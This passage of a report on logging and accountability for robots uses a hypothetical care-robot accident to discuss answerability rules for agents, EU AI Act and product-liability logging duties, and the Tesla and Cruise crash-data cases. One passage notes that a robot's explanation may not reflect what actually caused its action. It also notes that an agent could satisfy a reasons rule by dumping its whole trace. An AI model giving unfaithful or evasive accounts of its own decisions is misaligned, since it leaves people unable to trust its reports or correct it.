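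*Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, focuses on a fourth idea, answerability, which is the duty to give an account to someone entitled to ask for it. The paper repeats an example from Melvin Dubnick, who studies accountability in government. A bus passenger leaves a seat empty between two strangers, who meet and later marry. The passenger is partly responsible for the marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it.

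| | Question in Rose's case | What the log can contribute | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why did no alarm go out? | The failing connection, the missing belief and the order of events | Evidence from the flat, and tests of rival causes |
| Answerability | Who owes Rose's family an explanation? | The material for the answer | A law, contract or rule that names the person and sets a deadline |
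| Blame | Did somebody fail to do what they should have done? | What each person saw, commanded and changed | Their training, workload and instructions |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | Evidence of a defect or of misuse | Legal rules on defects and proof, and a court to apply them |

Even a correct causal finding can lead an investigator to blame the wrong person. Kacianka and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's order. The prisoner would have died even if one of them had not fired, so a simple counterfactual test clears each rifleman. Rose's bracelet presents the same difficulty. It could not raise the alarm because she was not wearing it and its connection to the hub was failing. The manufacturer could truthfully say that repairing the connection would not have made the bracelet work that day, and Rose could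 say the same about wearing it. An investigator therefore has to test the two causes together.

Kacianka and colleagues suggest software that combines the log with a model of the robot and a model of the physical world, then lists possible causes and suspects. They do not expect the software to find a single answer, and they leave the decision about liability to people.

### A formal duty to answer

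Cranefield and colleagues express answerability as a rule for software agents that reason with goals and plans, including BDI agents. In simplified notation, where t is the time of the question, the rule is:

P asks A question q at time t ∧ q ∈ QL ∧ q ∈ S ⇒ A must give P a valid reply before t + rt, using its reasoning since t − δt

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent that owes the account | Rose's robot |
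| P | The person entitled to ask | Rose's daughter |
| QL | The language for questions | "Why did you…?" and "Why didn't you…?" |
| S | The permitted subjects | Decisions about calling for help |
| δt | How far back the questions may go | 24 hours |
| rt | The time limit for a reply | 10 seconds |

Here ∧ means "and", ∈ means "belongs to" and ⇒ introduces the obligation. If Rose's daughter has just asked a permitted question, the robot must give her a valid reply within 10 seconds.

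The robot can only do this if it has kept a trace of its reasoning. The trace has to include options the robot considered but did not select, plans that failed, and rules whose conditions were false. The Gwendolen trace described earlier leaves out the false conditions, so a robot that used it could not explain why it never called for help.

A designer may store a smaller trace if it leads to the same answer as the full trace for every permitted question. This saves space, but the designer has to choose which subjects the questions can cover before anyone knows what will go wrong. A trace reduced to decisions about calling for help could not show whether the robot had blocked Rose's way to the door. The robot can therefore use the reduced trace to answer questions, but the reduced trace is not suitable as the only forensic log.

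Under the definition of a valid reply, the robot may say it has no answer if the trace for the period δt does not contain one. If δt is 24 hours, a daughter who asks about the fall two days later would get a valid reply with no information about it.

If the trace contains the answer, the robot has to give the correct answer and its reasons. It must include enough reasons that, if they were removed from the trace, the rest would no longer support the answer. Suppose the trace shows that Rose was not wearing her bracelet and that the hub was offline, and either fact alone explains why the bracelet raised no alarm. A robot that mentioned only the bracelet would break the rule, because the hub entry would still support the answer. The rule would therefore prevent an account that put all the blame on Rose.

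Cranefield and colleagues' rule for giving reasons would not prevent an unreadable reply. If the robot sent its entire trace as its reasons, nothing would remain in the trace to support the answer, so the reply would be valid under the rule. The researchers acknowledge that the rule does not fully specify which reasons to give, and they expect a dialogue to fill the gap. Their paper does not test the rule on a working agent.

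### Can a robot's own account count as accountability?

According to the literature that Cranefield and colleagues survey, accountability has three phases. Someone gives an account, the person entitled to it questions and challenges it, and that person then reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction.

In the first phase, a BDI robot with a complete trace could explain its action. A robot with a learned controller could also produce an explanation, but the reason it gives may not have caused its action. In the second phase, Rose's daughter might object that the robot should have phoned her as soon as the hub went offline. Cranefield and colleagues want an agent to be able to defend or give up its beliefs, plans and values in such a discussion. Users can get answers to follow-up questions through the "Why did you do that?" button, but the system behind it cannot consider an objection.

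A robot fails the third phase. Cranefield and colleagues cite the researcher Jonathan Fox, who calls answerability without consequences "soft" accountability and answerability with sanctions "hard" accountability. They want an agent to expect sanctions so that it prioritizes the goals it is accountable for. A designer could build this in as a penalty score, but that would not pay for Rose's hospital treatment, so a sanction that matters to her has to fall on a person or a company.

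The robot's account can still help the organisation learn. Cranefield and colleagues want an agent to be able to change its plans after such a dialogue, for example by adding a rule to phone the daughter whenever the hub has been offline for five minutes. After an accident, the investigator should copy the old rules before the robot changes them, because the change would destroy evidence of the fault.

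The robot's account is therefore better treated as evidence for holding people accountable than as accountability in itself. Cranefield and colleagues mention a management tool, the RACI matrix, that could link this evidence to an accountable person. It allows several people to be responsible for doing a task but makes exactly one accountable for it. If, before the accident, a care company had named the person accountable for the connection in Rose's flat, that person would have to answer for the failures recorded in the log.

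### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes logging duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the text after the July 2026 changes.

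- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The record has to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They have to be able to notice anomalies, interpret and override the system's output, and bring it to a safe stop. They also have to be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
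- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to do the same with the logs under their control. They also have to tell the provider about a serious incident, and they take over its reporting duty if they cannot reach it.
- **Article 73** requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 10 days after a death, 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days in other cases. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

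Article 12 comes closest to requiring a forensic log, and Article 14 to requiring a run-time log. Article 14 leaves the form of oversight open, so a stop button and a camera view might satisfy it for a simple robot.

None of these articles lists what a robot should record. The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* concludes that providers of other systems should work out the necessary data from the system's purpose and risk assessment. The purposes in Article 12 put some limit on that choice, because a log containing only error codes would hardly help anyone identify a robot that drives too close to people.

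Six months is much longer than most of the recorders described earlier can cover. At one decision a second and 2 kilobytes per decision, the decision log alone needs:

2,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds a day × 183 days = 31.6 GB

This just fits on a 32 GB card. Recording motor data at 100 Hz and an image every 10 seconds takes 201 MB an hour, or 883 GB over the same period. A provider might therefore keep decisions for six months and images for a few days. Deleting the images early would also protect Rose's privacy, but an investigator who started three months later could not check the robot's decisions against the camera images.

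Article 21 gives authorities access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request, but it gives injured people like Rose no such right. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. So if Rose had bought the robot herself and its log never left the machine, neither Article 19 nor Article 26 would require anyone to keep the log.

### The 2026 postponement

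The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I.

The Regulation did not postpone the chapter containing Article 73. Mahale points to a similar mismatch with Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. That right has applied since August 2026, but the logs that could support an explanation will not be compulsory until December 2027. However, both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were also postponed, so the articles may have little effect until then.

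Older models may remain exempt from the requirements for much longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A buyer who wants a proper log from an older model should therefore ask for it in the contract.

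A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. The 2026 Regulation lists delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. A provider can use the draft as guidance, but a legal presumption of compliance comes only from following a finished standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

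### Which robots each law covers

The 2026 Regulation also moved machinery from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where the Act's logging articles do not apply directly. A factory or warehouse robot that is high-risk only because it is machinery therefore falls outside Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 73. The Commission must add matching requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

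The new requirements must reflect the Act's technical requirements, which include Articles 12, 14, 17, 19, 72 and 73 but not Article 26. As a result, a manufacturer could have a duty to keep logs while a care company does not, even if the care company holds the only copy.

| Law | Robots covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex III | Robots with a listed use, such as a companion robot that infers emotions from people's faces | 2 December 2027 |
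| AI Act, Annex I, Section A | Certain robots under other product laws, such as medical robots that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, existing rules | Industrial robots and many service robots | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, future AI rules | Machinery with high-risk AI | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Product Liability Directive | Any robot that injures someone or damages private property | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

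Driverless cars and aircraft were already in Section B, so their own safety laws determine what they record.

How Rose's robot is classified depends partly on how its manufacturer describes it. As a medical device it could come under Section A, and as a household helper under the machinery rules. If it also inferred her mood from her face, the Annex III rules could apply to that function. In the product categories, the AI has to be a safety component or the product itself. A safety component is meant to reduce a danger, or would endanger people if it failed. Software that detects falls would probably qualify, but software that fetches drinks might not if its only purpose is convenience.

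### Machinery records

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, already contains some record-keeping rules, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. This annex is separate from Annex III of the AI Act.

- The machine has to collect evidence of interventions in safety-critical software and hardware, whether legitimate or not.
- A log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale has to remain available for five years after each upload.
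- Some machines have self-evolving behaviour and work with varying degrees of autonomy. Their software-based safety systems have to record data on safety-related decisions, which have to remain available for one year.

The first two rules would help when, as in the previous section, an overnight update replaces the software that was running during an accident. The third is the closest to a decision log, but its coverage is uncertain. A robot that goes on learning in Rose's flat clearly has self-evolving behaviour, but a neural network whose weights never change after the sale may not.

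The five-year log and the decision data serve "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance to an authority on request. A manufacturer might argue that these records therefore can't be used in a claim for damages. A claimant could reply that liability law has its own disclosure rule, and courts will have to decide how the two rules interact.

### Disclosure and presumptions in product liability

Under the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The Directive expressly covers software. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. If Rose sued the manufacturer under the new rules, the log could matter as follows:

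1. Rose presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the neighbour's statement and her hospital record.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also ask for the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if Rose shows an obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm she suffered.
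4. If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Rose may only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The Directive's preamble gives the lack of legally required logging functions as an example of a breach of safety rules. A missing recorder could therefore lead to a presumption against the manufacturer, even though no log exists to disclose. If no law required the recorder, this presumption would not apply, and the manufacturer could not disclose data it had never collected.

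An injured person generally has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A log kept for six months or a year may be deleted before they sue. A company that knows about an injury should keep the locked incident data until the time for claims has passed or any case has ended.

### The Tesla crash data

In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026), an article by a law firm that advises robot makers, describes three common kinds of claim. A log can help with each in a different way:

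- For a **manufacturing defect**, where one unit departs from its design, an investigator can compare its log with those of other units.
- For a **design defect**, where every unit has the same problem, replay can show whether a safer alternative would have acted differently.
- For a **failure to warn**, the log can show whether the robot was working outside its intended conditions and which alerts the user received.

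*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how hard it can be to obtain such data. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

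Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data. An expert working for them eventually recovered it from the car's computer, along with evidence of the upload, and Tesla then located its copy. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data, but as the defendant it had controlled the most accessible copy. A hash sent to an independent party at the time of the upload would have shown much earlier that the data existed.

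In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami awarded $329 million in damages, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and the driver 67 per cent, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the remaining $129 million plus all of the punitive damages, about $243 million in total. Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

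The case also shows why a log may not identify a single culprit. The record of the driver's foot on the accelerator supported Tesla's argument that he was to blame, while the data on what the car had detected supported the argument that its software should have done more. The jury accepted both arguments in part.

### Cruise's incomplete disclosures

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had the data it needed from the start. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the taxi's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

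Cruise employees knew about the dragging before they met regulators the next day. According to a review by lawyers Cruise hired, staff tried to play the full video at these meetings and relied on it to show what had happened. A poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen that part of the video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise disputed the department's account of the meeting.

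The written reports are less open to dispute. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

The failure was in what Cruise told the authorities. The recording was intact and the company had watched it, so neither hash chains nor better sensors would have prevented the failure. A regulator should therefore ask for the original data covering a fixed period, including the minutes after the impact, as well as a written summary. It should also copy the file instead of watching it over a video call.

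### Who chooses what goes into the log?

Even an accurate log can favour the manufacturer, because the manufacturer decides what it contains. Article 12 leaves the choice of events largely to the provider. Common standards would reduce this freedom, as would letting investigators request additional fields after an accident. The manufacturer knows the machine best and should help to choose the data, but an outside assessor could check the list against past accidents. For example, the assessor could check whether investigators would be able to tell from the log if a camera was dirty or the room was empty.

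The choice also affects who gets the blame. A log can easily record the exact moment when a supervisor missed an alert, but no robot's log records the decision two years earlier to give that supervisor 12 robots. In the earlier example, the robot would reach Rose in 10 seconds, but a busy supervisor needed 11 to stop it. A log with only the alert and the late command would make the supervisor look slow. If it also showed that the supervisor was dealing with another robot at the time, the investigator would have a reason to ask who had set the workload.

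*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for work that people share with high-risk AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It calls for a record of the interaction between people and AI, which would make it harder to treat the last person involved as the only cause of a failure.

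If a log records more of a supervisor's behaviour, an employer could use that record for discipline. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the car's operator and not Uber. A fair log should cover managers' decisions, including staffing levels, changes to alert thresholds and postponed repairs, in as much detail as operators' reactions. Supervisors should have access to records about themselves before an inquiry reaches its findings.

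### Does liability discourage recording?

A manufacturer may fear that a detailed log will be used against it. Suppose it expects ten claims of €100,000 each. A log would prove a defect in four of them, but without one only two claimants could prove their case. The manufacturer would therefore pay €400,000 in compensation if it kept a log, compared with €200,000 if it didn't.

Courts can reverse this incentive by presuming a defect whenever a required log is missing. In this invented example, if the manufacturer could rebut the presumption in only three of the ten cases, it would have to pay €700,000. Lawmakers need to specify the required data, because under a vague duty to log, the manufacturer could argue that it had recorded enough.

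Logs also protect companies against false or mistaken claims. In its Legal 500 article, the law firm advises robot makers to decide before an incident how long to keep sensor data and records of the model's decisions, and to keep design records for use in their defence. It also recommends that contracts set the terms of access to data after an incident. A care company should negotiate that clause carefully, since it may need the manufacturer's data to defend itself. The advice is some evidence that liability can encourage record-keeping, although a company could follow it and still choose a short retention period.

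### Safety investigations and lawsuits

A protected safety investigation and a lawsuit can use the same log for different purposes.

| | Protected safety investigation | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent a repeat | To decide who owes compensation |
| Control of the evidence | Independent investigators | The parties and the court |
| Witnesses | Can admit mistakes with less fear of the consequences | Have reason to be guarded |
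| Scope | Any cause worth correcting, including causes nobody is liable for | The claims that the parties bring |
| Result | Public findings and recommendations | Compensation, or a settlement that may be confidential |

In Fox's terms, a safety investigation provides mainly soft accountability. Investigators obtain answers, but someone else has to impose any sanction. That may be enough to get a backup connection installed in Rose's flat, but not to pay for her care. A lawsuit can provide compensation, and in *Benavides* a determined claimant uncovered data that earlier requests had not. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a claimant without money for experts might never have found the file.

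A supervisor's statement to safety investigators deserves stronger protection from disclosure than a robot's log. Disclosing statements would discourage witnesses from speaking, but disclosing a log cannot change what the robot has already recorded, so investigators and courts can both use copies of it. Keeping everything secret would leave injured people without evidence. US aviation law makes a similar distinction. Courts may not admit the NTSB's conclusions about an accident in a claim for damages, but they can generally use its investigators' factual findings.

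For robots, the independent custodian described earlier could hold the locked log and give each side an identical copy. Safety investigators could then start without waiting for a court to decide who may see the data. The investigators' interviews would remain separate, so a claimant's lawyers would have to question the witnesses themselves. Manufacturers would still have a reason to record too little, so this arrangement would work only if the law also set a minimum for what the robot must log.
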